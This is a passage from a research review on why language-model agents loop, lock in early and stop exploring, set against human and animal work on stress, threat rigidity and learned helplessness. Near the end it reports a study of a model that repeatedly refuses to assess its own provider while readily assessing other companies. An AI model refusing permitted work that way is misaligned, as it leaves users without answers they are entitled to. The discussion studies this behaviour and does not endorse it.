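Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, disagree with Pipis and colleagues about size and distillation. They built 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi, and report no significant link between a model's looping and either its size or whether it was distilled. The results change when split into number loops, in which the model repeats a string of digits, and statement loops, in which it repeats sentences.

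| Model | Number loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.14% | 44.86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.14% | 37.14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.00% | 36.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.86% | 10.43% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.99% | 5.43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.43% | 4.29% |

In both families, larger models had fewer statement loops, the kind that resemble an agent returning to the same idea. Number loops didn't become rarer with size, and in Qwen3 they became more common. The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Distillation evidently doesn't always make a model loop more. Duan, Pang and colleagues found that the distilled model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped on 15.43% of the problems, about half the rate of Qwen3-8B.

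More randomness reduced loops in this study too, but number loops persisted even at temperature 1. Commercial models looped less than most open ones. Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.71% of the problems when it reasoned before answering, and nearly all of these loops were number loops.

### Early commitment when options pay off

The loops above occur in text that a model writes for itself. To see whether models also narrow their choices when they get feedback on each one, researchers use the multi-armed bandit, a standard test of exploration named after slot machines. An agent chooses repeatedly among several options. Each option has a fixed but unknown chance of giving a reward, and the agent sees the result only for the option it picked. To find the best option, it must sometimes choose options that look worse so far.

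Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave GPT-4 five buttons. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%. They call a run a suffix failure if, after some round, the agent never presses the best button again. With a plain prompt and temperature zero, this happened in more than 60% of GPT-4's 20 runs of 500 rounds. In runs of 100 rounds, GPT-4 ignored the best button for the whole second half in five of ten runs at temperature zero and four of ten at temperature 1. With so few runs, that difference means little, but raising the temperature clearly didn't solve the problem.

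A simple greedy strategy, which tries each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average reward, fails in the same way. The best button gives no reward on its first try 40% of the time, and in 87% of those cases at least one other button gives one on its own first try. That other button's average can never fall back to zero, so the strategy never returns to the best button, whose average stays at zero. This alone causes about 35% of runs to fail. In 48% of the researchers' simulated runs, the strategy never pressed the best button during the second half.

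GPT-4 did explore well with one of the prompts, which hinted at the need to explore, listed each button's average reward and asked the model to reason step by step. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its failure on five buttons is, by itself, weak evidence about current systems. But newer models also commit early. One task in *Failing to Explore* is a tree of hidden rewards in which some branches give high rewards at first and then stall, while the good ones start low and keep rising. With 36 queries, GPT-5's best reward was only 62% as high as that of a simple, partly random strategy, and with 60 queries it was 79% as high. Every step into a bad branch gave some reward, so a model could stay there without ever failing. Similarly, in one of Karim and Keon's simulated laboratories, a basic scripted strategy made a better final pick than any of the five models.

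### Greediness and frequency bias

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, distinguish two tendencies that both look like narrowed exploration. Greediness is favouring the best of the few options tried so far. Frequency bias is picking whichever option appears most often in the transcript, even if its rewards are low.

One study measured greediness with ten buttons and 50 rounds, using three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The smallest model (2B) tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones (9B and 27B) tried 65%. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, all three tried only about 25%. Hardly any model tried a new button after the first ten rounds.

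To test for frequency bias, the researchers wrote artificial histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times. The smallest model picked the most frequent button in 96% of cases, and the entropy of its choice fell as the number of repetitions rose. The largest model picked it in only 14% of cases and became less certain as the repetitions increased, but it was still greedy. So frequency bias, which resembles the copying of recorded failures, seems to weaken as models get larger.

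The 27B model also often failed to act on its own calculations. The researchers asked it to score the buttons with the standard upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which adds a bonus for options the agent has rarely tried. It identified the best-scoring button 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried instead. Fine-tuning with rewards for good choices reduced both habits in the smallest model but didn't remove them.

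### Two helpers and fifty rounds

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* shows the same early commitment in a task closer to an agent's work. In each round, an agent passes an arithmetic question to one of two helpers, which answer correctly 60% and 50% of the time. The prompt lists both helpers' records and includes a reminder that a helper with few attempts may deserve another try. The researchers ran the task 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

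In most runs, the agent settled early on one helper and gave it nearly all 50 questions, and in many runs that helper was the worse one. The agents did this even when both helpers were equally good and sticking with one did no harm. But Qwen2.5-7B also often gave almost every question to a helper that was right 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time. It ran at temperature 1.2, so low randomness can't explain its behaviour. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two agents in several versions of the test, but in a larger experiment with four different models, it consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 exchanges.

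The researchers compared the agents with the UCB rule, which picks the helper with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the share of questions that helper $i$ has answered correctly, $n_i$ is the number of questions it has had, and $t$ is the round. At $t = 10$, a helper with 6 correct answers out of 9 scores 1.17, and a helper that got its only question wrong scores 1.52. The rule therefore gives the unlucky helper a second chance.

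One experiment tested what the agents lacked by having Qwen2.5-7B choose between two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 40%. In half of the runs, the model chose the worse helper for most of the last ten rounds. That share fell to 23.3% when the prompt included the formula and to zero when a separate program calculated the scores. The model could follow a good exploration strategy when a program did the calculations, but it didn't come up with one by itself and often failed to carry one out unaided.

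An agent can also settle on an action before it finishes reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers cut off agents' reasoning at successive points and forced them to choose an action. The choice changed six times on average before settling, which suggests that agents do weigh alternatives, but it typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the agent also stated its decision in words, the choice had nearly always settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

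### The pull of a promising name

A model's training also affects which option it settles on. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models a choice of three farm fields with different yields and varied only the fields' names. When the names were random strings such as "f4tjo5", the models explored about as much as the UCB rule. When the worst field was named "Productive Grassland" and the best "Arid Desert", OLMo-3.1-32B chose the worst field almost every time. It scored 0.97 on a scale of lost yield where 0 means always choosing the best field and 1 always the worst. Qwen3-32B scored 0.28, and the misleading names had no effect on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored 0.15 with either set of names.

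In the shop repair, "rounding error" sounds promising but is the wrong option. A model's associations with an option's name are often useful, though. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that models help to explore large sets of meaningful options because they can suggest good candidates to try.

Austin and colleagues also changed the payoffs from positive to negative numbers. The models then explored much more, and the misleading names influenced them much less. If bad results narrowed a model's search as stress can narrow a person's attention, the models should have explored less. The researchers suggest that models learn from training text that rewards are usually positive, so they respond to a negative number as if something better must exist.

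These experiments explain only part of what failing agents do. A greedy agent stays with an option that has been rewarded at least once, whereas the shop agent stays with an edit that has never worked. The maze results match the shop agent's behavior better, because a model in the mazes returned to choices that had given it no reward.

### Why a link between failure and repetition proves little

The difference between 51% and 13% is enough to make failing runs look repetitive even if failure has no effect on behaviour. Suppose a model solves 45 of 50 easy problems and 10 of 50 hard ones, and loops on 13% of the easy problems and 51% of the hard ones, whether or not it solves them. It would loop in 47% of its failing runs and 20% of its successful ones, only because 40 of its 45 failures are on hard problems, compared with 10 of its 55 successes.

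More repetition in failing runs is therefore not evidence of a stress-like state. If loops cause failure, failing runs would contain more repetition than successful ones even when the problems are equally hard.

Difficulty could still cause loops through a state like frustration. Duan, Pang and colleagues found that sentences like "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try" often come just before a statement loop, and a reader could easily take them for frustration. But hard choices and greedy decoding were enough to make the small transformer in the maze experiments loop, and it hardly looped at all when the choice was easy. Its training text contained only numbered points and walks between them, with no words from which it could have learned to imitate frustration.

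## Whether stress-like prompts narrow what a model tries

Unlike the small transformer in the maze experiments, language models were trained on many descriptions of how frustrated, angry and frightened people behave. A stressful prompt might therefore change what a model tries even if copying, randomness and task difficulty stay the same. At least two studies have tested this by giving models emotional text before a game that rewards exploration. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing how stress affects exploration in people and animals, and psychologists have reached conflicting conclusions about that.

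### Arousal, threat and attention

The usual source for the idea that stress narrows attention is *The Effect of Emotion on Cue Utilization and the Organization of Behavior* (Easterbrook, 1959), a review of about 60 earlier studies of rats and people. Easterbrook argued that as arousal rises, an animal or person uses fewer of the cues in its surroundings, dropping the peripheral ones and keeping those that matter most to the task. In some of the experiments, people steered a pointer to follow a target while also watching for signals elsewhere. High arousal improved their tracking but made them worse at noticing the signals.

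On this view, narrowing helps when the task depends only on central cues and hurts when the answer depends on peripheral ones. In the shop repair, the function that adds up the order is central and the settings file is peripheral, so narrowing would hurt.

A later paper, *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link between Arousal and Focus*, reports eight studies suggesting that arousal doesn't always narrow attention. It proposes that people instead use their arousal as information, for example about how urgent a situation is. Another, *Threat But Not Arousal Narrows Attention*, measured pupil size and eye movements and attributes the narrowing to threat rather than arousal.

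According to the review *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981), a threatened person, group or company takes in less information, concentrates control in fewer hands and falls back on the response it has learned best. In a study of a company that was cutting jobs, Amabile and Conti (1999) give the theory's definition of a threat as an event that people expect to harm their vital interests. A failing test in an online shop hardly meets this definition, but a prompt that warns the agent it could be shut down might.

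The theory is still imprecise after more than forty years. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Old Habits Die Hard* and asked scholars to clarify which threats produce rigid responses and under what conditions.

### Staying too long at an apple tree

Lenow, Constantino and colleagues (2017), in *Chronic and Acute Stress Promote Overexploitation in Serial Decision Making*, measured exploration directly. Of the 65 people in their analysis, 36 held an arm in ice-cold water for three minutes, which causes mild to moderate stress, and 29 held an arm in warm water. They then played a computer game in which they picked apples for money. A new tree gave about 10 apples on the first harvest, and each further harvest gave on average 88% of the one before. Players could either harvest the same tree again, which took 3 seconds, or travel to a new one, which took 6 seconds in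 some orchards and 12 in others.

The best policy is to leave a tree when the next harvest is likely to bring less than the same time would earn on average in that orchard:

$$\kappa s_i < \rho h$$

Here $s_i$ is the latest harvest, $\kappa = 0.88$ is the average rate of decline, $\rho$ is the orchard's average yield per second and $h$ is the 3 seconds a harvest takes. The right-hand side is 6.52 apples when travel takes 6 seconds and 5.31 when it takes 12. A typical tree gives 10, 8.8, 7.7, 6.8, 6.0 and 5.3 apples, so a player should leave after about four harvests when travel takes 6 seconds and about five when it takes 12.

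Players whose cortisol (a stress hormone) rose more stayed longer at a tree, letting its yield fall a further 0.37 apples per standard deviation of cortisol response. Players who had reported more stress over the past month also stayed longer, letting the yield fall a further 0.49 apples per standard deviation. Both effects are modest, since a single harvest late in a tree's life lowers the yield by about 0.6 apples.

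The ice water raised cortisol, but being in the ice-water group did not by itself predict when people left. The link between stress and staying therefore comes from differences between people, and those who react strongly to cold water may differ in other ways. A later foraging study, *Emotional reactivity and decision-making under social deprivation*, found that people with more variable negative feelings stayed too long, while the average level of those feelings and a general tendency toward anxiety made no difference.

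Lenow and colleagues suggest that stress makes the surroundings seem poorer, so a tree with a shrinking yield looks better than the unknown next one. This explanation doesn't require narrowed attention, because a stressed player would still see the alternatives but expect little from them.

A related claim is that stress makes people act from habit. In experiments by Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf, published in 2009 and 2010, people learned which symbols on a screen were most likely to bring them chocolate milk or orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Stressed people kept choosing the symbol for the flavor they no longer wanted.

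Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both experiments exactly, with final samples of 80 and 95 people, and did not get this result. Even the unstressed people did not turn away from the food they were full of. The control group showed no goal-directed behaviour, so the experiments could not show whether stress reduced it. There is still other evidence for the effect. In *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning*, stressed people learned as well as others but reacted less when a reward lost its value.

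### When anxiety or failure widens the search

Lloyd, Roiser and colleagues (2024), in *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety*, predicted that anxiety would be associated with more exploration, because trying an unfamiliar option is a way to reduce uncertainty. Some of the anxiety studies they reviewed found more exploration, and others found less.

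Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as exploration. Directed exploration is choosing an option because little is known about it, while random exploration is choosing less consistently. In a sample of 414 people, *Lower Levels of Directed Exploration and Reflective Thinking* found that those who felt more anxious at the time did less directed exploration, but it found no link between anxiety and random exploration. *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* found that people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression chose new options slightly more often (a correlation of 0.19), again with no clear link to random choice. These results are a reason to be cautious about claims that anxiety makes people explore at random.

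The link between anxiety and information seeking may also depend on price. *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety* reports that people with more bodily anxiety sought more information when it cost money and less when it was free.

Lasting anxiety and temporary anxiety can also have opposite effects. *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders* reports that people with affective disorders explored more than others, but explored less while breathing through a mask that restricted their air. In *Alterations in the amplitude and burst rate of beta oscillations*, people made anxious while they tried out rhythms on a keyboard varied their timing less, and scored lower when they later had to learn a rewarded rhythm. People made anxious only during the learning phase did about as well as the control group. An agent in a failing run resembles these temporarily anxious people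 more than it resembles someone with an anxiety disorder, so the evidence that temporary anxiety narrows exploration is more relevant.

Failure without any threat can have the opposite effect. In 1951, Joseph Antonitis trained rats to poke their noses through a long slot for food. They settled on a few positions while the food kept coming, and spread out along the slot when it stopped. In 2001, Allen Neuringer and colleagues studied rats that had earned food with short sequences of responses. After the food stopped, the rats mostly kept to their usual sequences but produced the rare ones more often than before. In both studies the behaviour had once worked, whereas the shop agent's rounding edit never had.

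In 1990, Charles Carver and Michael Scheier also proposed that frustration interrupts a failing approach. They argue that people compare their progress towards a goal with the progress they expected, and feel bad when they fall behind. The bad feeling leads them to try harder or to stop and judge whether they can still succeed. If they think they can, they renew their effort, perhaps by another route. Otherwise, they tend to withdraw. Herbert Simon had similarly described emotion in the 1960s as an interruption mechanism that lets a mind working on one thing at a time respond to urgent needs.

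The table applies these theories to the shop agent after several failed rounding edits.

| Theory | Trigger | What the agent should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed attention (Easterbrook) | High arousal | Keep working on the rounding code and overlook the settings file, even if it is in view |
| Threat rigidity (Staw and colleagues) | Danger to its vital interests | Fall back on the repair it knows best |
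| Poorer surroundings (Lenow and colleagues) | Stress | Stay with rounding because the other files seem unpromising |
| Variation after lost reward | An approach that used to work stops working | Mostly repeat itself, with more unusual attempts mixed in |
| Progress monitoring (Carver and Scheier) | Slower progress than expected | Reconsider the diagnosis, then try another route or stop |

Researchers could cite the first three rows if failing agents try fewer things, or the last two if they try more. An experiment can therefore count against the analogy with stress only if researchers name the theory before they run it.

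### Anxious text before a two-armed bandit

The first version of *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues, April 2023) directly tested how emotional text affects exploration in GPT-3.5. After reading the text, the model chose repeatedly between two options with unknown payoffs. It explored more after anxious text than after happy text, which is the opposite of what narrowed attention would predict.

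This result could mean that anxiety increases exploration or that happy text reduces it. Distinguishing these requires a comparison with neutral text, but the first version reports the rewards in that comparison inconsistently.

The later version omits the experiment, and its title mentions only bias, whereas the original title also mentioned exploration. It covers twelve models, six of which gave consistent answers to an anxiety questionnaire. It tests whether anxious text makes those six give more prejudiced answers to ambiguous questions.

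That experiment did have a neutral control. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote texts of about 100 words on something that made them anxious, and for the control they wrote about a fact they knew, such as who invented the chocolate chip cookie. In a regression that also included each text's score on the anxiety questionnaire, both kinds of text roughly doubled the odds of a biased answer compared with no text. Texts with higher anxiety scores were associated with somewhat more bias, but much of the change came from putting any text in front of the question. Researchers who compare an emotional story with no story can therefore easily mistake the effect of added text for an effect of emotion.

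### Anger in the Iowa Gambling Task

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, used a longer game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Antoine Bechara and colleagues introduced it in 1994 to study people with brain damage. The player starts with a loan of $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card pays some money, but some cards also carry a penalty. The last column shows the average result in the original version of the game.

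| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent | −$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare but very large | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent but small | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare and moderate | +$250 |

A player has to discover that the two decks with the smaller gains, C and D, are the better ones. The score is the number of cards drawn from C and D minus the number drawn from A and B, so over 20 rounds it can range from −20 to +20.

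#### How the researchers induced anger

Before the game, the model wrote a scene of about 100 words that would make it angry, without naming the emotion. In one example, a friend loses a job to someone who contributed nothing, and the employer dismisses it with a sarcastic remark. The researchers placed the scene in the conversation as the model's reply to a question about how it was feeling. The rules of the game and the first round followed.

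Three human readers each identified the intended emotion in at least 73 of 80 such scenes, which confirms that the texts describe anger. Determining whether the texts also put the model into a distress-like state requires looking at its internal activity.

GPT-oss-20b, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B each played in three harnesses. The simplest, called Query, listed all past choices and results in each prompt. ReAct had the model write a short piece of reasoning before each choice, and Reflexion had it keep a short memory of lessons learned. Each pairing of model and harness played 18 games with anger and 18 without, at temperature 1.

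#### Early search and lock-in

Ho and colleagues measured early exploration as the number of different decks the agent tried in the first ten rounds. They dated lock-in to the start of the agent's first run of three identical choices. If that run is deck A in rounds 5, 6 and 7, lock-in is round 5.

This is a weak form of lock-in because the agent can change decks in round 8. An agent choosing at random would lock in around round 19 on average. An agent that sampled each deck three times in turn would lock in at round 1, even though it would have tried all four decks by round 10.

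Anger affected exploration most in the Query harness. The table gives these effects as Cohen's $d$, the difference between angry and ordinary games divided by the typical spread between games. A negative number means the angry agent tried fewer decks.

| Model (Query harness) | Effect of anger on early exploration ($d$) | Change in score, rounds 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.85 | −0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.87 | −5.89 |
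| GPT-oss-20b | +0.33 | +1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.56 | −2.56 |

Anger prompts narrowed early search in the two Qwen models and, if anything, widened it in the other two. They also made lock-in happen about 11 rounds earlier in Qwen2.5-7B ($d = -1.29$, $p = 0.0003$) and delayed it in GPT-oss-20b ($d = +0.85$). The Qwen2.5-7B result remains significant after correcting for the twelve combinations of model and harness tested. In the ReAct and Reflexion harnesses, the effects on exploration were smaller and mostly negative.

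Trying more decks didn't reliably lead to higher scores. In the anger condition, Qwen3-4B tried fewer decks but scored about the same, while Llama tried more and scored lower. None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant.

#### No stable effect on later choices

The researchers compared angry and ordinary games on four performance measures for all twelve combinations. Two of these 48 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. Over all 100 rounds, GPT-oss-20b in the Reflexion harness scored similarly whichever emotion it started with.

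However, the test was probably less sensitive than Ho and colleagues estimate. They put the smallest difference their design could detect for Qwen2.5-7B in the Query harness at 3.8 points, but that figure matches the variation in the first 20 rounds. Based on the $p$-value for rounds 21 to 40 (0.108), a difference would have had to be about 10 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The observed drop of 5.89 points, equal to moving about three cards from good decks to bad ones, could therefore be real.

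The researchers found no general effect of anger, so they looked for conditions under which it might matter. With GPT-oss-20b in the Reflexion harness, ordinary agents that had drawn mostly from the bad decks in the first 20 rounds tended to switch to the good ones in the next 20, and angry agents did so less. This difference was not significant in the other models.

This sounds like perseveration, but a further analysis of the same agent complicates that reading. The researchers fitted its choices to a formula in which the probability of picking deck $d$ is

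$$P(d) \propto \exp(\beta \mu_d + \gamma \sigma_d), \qquad \sigma_d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_d + 1}}$$

Here $\mu_d$ is the average result from the deck so far and $n_d$ is how many times the agent has drawn from it. An untouched deck has $\sigma_d = 1$, and a deck drawn eight times has $\sigma_d = 1/3$. A high $\beta$ means the agent follows past results, and a high $\gamma$ means it prefers decks it knows little about. In the angry games, $\beta$ was lower around rounds 21 to 30 and $\gamma$ was somewhat higher between rounds 20 and 40. The angry agent seems to have given less weight to its losses and, if anything, become more willing to try unfamiliar decks. This pattern doesn't fit well with stress theories that predict a narrower search.

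An agent can vary its choices without learning from them. In all 18 of its ordinary games, Qwen2.5-7B in the ReAct harness scored exactly zero in both the first and the second 20 rounds. The researchers had shuffled the positions of the good decks between games, so the likeliest explanation is that the agent went through the four decks in a fixed order. It would then have had the highest possible entropy over the decks without learning anything from the penalties.

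#### An angry story or any story

The ordinary games began without a story, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of anger from the effect of adding 100 words about an event in the model's supposed past. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that even a text about cookies changed their models' answers. Comparing against a neutral story in the same place in the conversation would show how much of the effect in the Qwen models depends on anger.

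Both studies also introduced the emotion before the task began, with an anxious text for the bandit players and an angry one for the card players. The same kinds of losses then occurred in the angry and ordinary games, so neither study tests whether an agent's own failures put it in a state that narrows its search. The closest evidence on bad results within a task comes from the farm-field experiments, in which models explored more when payoffs were negative.

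Ho and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding, weakening or removing emotional memories after particular wins and losses. In the card game, researchers could give one agent an angry memory and another a neutral memory straight after the same large penalty from deck B, then compare their next ten choices.

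## Learned helplessness and agents that give up

Learned helplessness is about whether an agent keeps trying after failures it could not control, while theories of stress are about what a failing agent tries next.

Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, demonstrated the effect in dogs. They strapped the dogs into a hammock and gave most of them electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. About 24 hours later, they put each dog in a two-compartment box where it could end a shock by jumping over a barrier. Of the eight dogs that had received 64 five-second shocks, five never escaped in ten trials, compared with one of the eight dogs that had received no earlier shocks. The helpless dogs barked and ran at first, like the others, but soon went quiet and sat through the shock. They were able to jump, and some did so between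 trials.

Overmier and Seligman found evidence against two simpler explanations. Dogs that the researchers had temporarily paralysed during the first shocks also failed to escape later, which suggests the cause was not some movement the dogs had learned in the hammock to ease the pain and that later kept them from jumping. A stronger shock in the box did not get the dogs moving either, which suggests they had not just grown used to shocks.

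### The three-group design

These experiments did not show whether the dogs became passive because they lacked control or because of the shocks alone. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated the two explanations using three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group could stop each shock in the hammock by pressing a panel with their heads. In the yoked group, pressing the panel did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the escape group's average shock on the same trial. The third group received no shocks in the hammock. A day later, all three groups had ten trials in the box.

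| Group | Average time to respond | Failed escapes (of 10) | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could stop the shocks | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Same shocks, no control | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No earlier shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The escape and yoked groups had received the same amount of shock, so the amount can't explain the difference between them. The escape group performed as well as the group that received no shocks, so shocks that the dogs could stop did no measurable damage to their later learning.

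*From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) reports that equal shocks reduce rats' liking for sugar water whether or not the rats can stop them. Without the escape group, whose rats can stop the shocks, researchers could mistake this for an effect of helplessness.

In Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, control has an exact definition. An animal has no control over an outcome $O$ if, for every response $R$ it can make,

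$$P(O \mid R) = P(O \mid \text{not } R)$$

Uncontrollable failure is different from frequent failure. If a shock has a 40% chance of ending within five seconds whether or not the dog presses the panel, pressing gives the dog no control. If pressing raises that chance to 90%, the dog has control, even though pressing still sometimes fails.

Seligman and Maier also found that earlier success protected dogs against learned helplessness. Dogs that had learned to escape in the box before receiving shocks they could not stop later escaped normally. During those shocks, they also pressed the useless panels more often than dogs without that experience.

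Maier and Seligman report that about two thirds of some 150 dogs became helpless, while the rest escaped like untreated dogs. In rats, helplessness appeared only when the later task was fairly hard, such as pressing a bar three times instead of once.

An experiment with people comes closer to an agent's situation, because it involved failed answers instead of pain. In *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, Hiroto and Seligman (1975) asked some students to work out which feature of a pattern was correct. For one group, no feature was correct, and the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" in a fixed order whatever they chose. These students later did worse at stopping a loud noise and at solving anagrams. However, the groups did not fail equally, because the students with solvable problems found the answers, while the others were told that all their final answers were wrong.

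### Whether animals learn helplessness or control

Seligman and Maier originally proposed that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered, and expected this to remain true in the box. In 2016, they reversed this explanation, proposing that passivity is the default response to prolonged harm and that animals instead learn that they have control.

Baratta and colleagues describe how prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-producing cells in a rat's brainstem, which makes the animal passive later. When a rat can stop the shocks by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and inhibits those cells. When researchers silenced that part of the cortex in rats that could stop the shocks, the rats learned to turn the wheel normally but later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated the same area in rats that could not stop the shocks,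 those rats later escaped well.

The revision also explains why helplessness fades, since the brainstem cells stay unusually sensitive for only a few days. In Overmier and Seligman's dogs, helplessness was gone after 48 hours, which would be odd if the dogs had learned a lasting lesson. Most of the research behind the revision used male rats, and in female rats control did not protect against later passivity under the usual procedure.

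The revision weakens the analogy with agents. In the original account, helplessness requires only a learned expectation, which a language model could form from its transcript, but in the revised account it depends on a brain circuit that a language model doesn't have. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) argues that an uncontrollable shock and an uncontrollable failure carry the same information, that one's actions don't change the outcome. But if the revised account is right, this information isn't what makes a rat passive, so an agent could have it and keep trying. The paper calls for the kind of evidence that separated the two accounts in rats before anyone treats the agent as a model of the condition.

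### How people explain their failures

In *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) argue that how far helplessness spreads depends on what people blame for their failure. A cause is internal to the person if others could have succeeded, and external if anyone would have failed. A stable cause lasts, and a global cause affects many tasks. A student who blames a bad mathematics score on low intelligence will expect to fail the verbal test an hour later, but one who blames poor mathematical ability will not, because that cause is specific to mathematics.

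*Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* reports that depressed people who had failed at unsolvable problems did much better on later anagrams when they blamed the problems' difficulty instead of their own incompetence, which fits this theory.

An agent's error messages often state the cause of a failure. The table applies the theory to four invented messages.

| Error message | Type of cause | Predicted behaviour |
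|---|---|---|
| The image tool is restarting | External, temporary, specific | Tries the tool again later and uses other tools as usual |
| This account may not use the image tool | Internal, stable, specific | Avoids the image tool and uses others as usual |
| All tools are offline until noon | External, temporary, global | Stops now and resumes later |
| This account may not use any tools | Internal, stable, global | Stops on this task and later ones |

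If the messages are true, all four responses are sensible and don't indicate anything like helplessness. The agent gives up only if it draws a global conclusion from a specific message, for example by deciding after the first message that no tool will work.

*Causal inference and learned helplessness* (Hew and Bramley, 2026) describes helplessness as a person's failure either to work out that an action affects the outcome or to use that knowledge in a plan. In the shop repair, the agent might not realise that the settings file affects the total, or it might have read the file and still not try changing the rate.

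In the experiment, 93 people played a game with three sliders, X, Y and Z. Players lost one point each time they moved X or Y, and earned five points whenever Z was in a target zone. For half of the players, the sliders influenced one another only weakly and erratically during training. In the test rounds, everyone had the same good control, but players who had poor control in training made fewer moves (4.57 fewer in the fitted model). Whether a player correctly named a real causal link did not help predict how many moves they made, so helpless behaviour did not depend on misunderstanding the system.

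The size of the target zone made no difference to the number of moves either. This conflicts with *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence* (Teodorescu and Erev, 2014), which found that people explore less when exploring is rarely rewarded, and that the rarity of rewards predicts exploration better than perceived control does. Hew and Bramley did not use a yoked group, and their poor-control condition combined weak influence with extra noise, so it is unclear which discouraged the players.

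### What helplessness would look like in an agent

The main prediction from the three-group design is that an agent should try less after failures it could not control than after equally many failures it could end by its own actions. The effect should also carry over to a new, solvable task, as it did from the hammock to the box. Earlier success should protect the agent, so one that solved several tasks before the uncontrollable failures should not become passive.

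None of this describes the shop agent, which made eight rounding edits. Perseveration is nearly the opposite of giving up, because a perseverating agent keeps trying something the evidence has ruled out, while an agent that gives up makes too few attempts at something that would work. If helplessness is used to explain both, no log could count as evidence against it. In *Failure as a Process*, only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after lock-in, and some of those agents may have had good reason to stop, so helplessness could explain that minority at most.

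Dogs that had learned to escape shocks before receiving uncontrollable ones are a better comparison for an agent that keeps repeating failed actions, because those dogs kept pressing panels that did nothing. Training rewards models for solving tasks, so it might make them similarly persistent when a task has no solution. If so, long runs of useless edits would be a sign that training had protected the agent from helplessness.

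Helplessness could also come after perseveration. The yoked dogs typically kept pressing for about 30 trials before they stopped. A researcher who expects the same pattern in agents should state in advance roughly how many failures will come before quitting, since any run that ends in quitting must have had some attempts before it.

### What experiments on models have found

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager et al., 2025) tested whether agents look for another route when a tool fails for reasons they can't control. The agents had to answer 830 questions using 4,450 small programs, or functions, which they found through a search tool. Every question had at least two solutions that used different functions. When an agent called a function that would have led to the answer, the harness could disable it and return a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different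 function."

| Model | Correct, nothing disabled | Correct, first route disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

These large drops are not evidence of helplessness, because disabling a function removes one of the known solutions and makes the question harder even for an agent that failure doesn't affect. To separate this effect from helplessness, the researchers could have removed the function from the library before the run, so that the agent had the same remaining options but hadn't seen an error.

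The failures also suggest that the agents had trouble finding the alternative more than they were reluctant to try it. In 53% to 66% of failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues listed only the three necessary functions in the prompt, so that no search was needed, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy after the error.

They also removed every useful function, which made the questions unsolvable. Llama 3.3 often stopped before using all its turns, while Qwen 2.5 usually carried on. Llama's behaviour was correct, since no workable action was left. Both models are now old. The experiment also had no condition in which agents met the same errors but could end them.

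*State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) uses "learned incapacity" to describe selective refusal in a single 86-turn conversation. The model readily assessed outside companies but repeatedly said it could not assess its own provider or the provider's policies. Lee draws on learned helplessness as an analogy and makes no claim about the model's internal workings. The conversation did not include a series of uncontrollable failures followed by a solvable task, so it is not evidence about whether failure makes agents quit.

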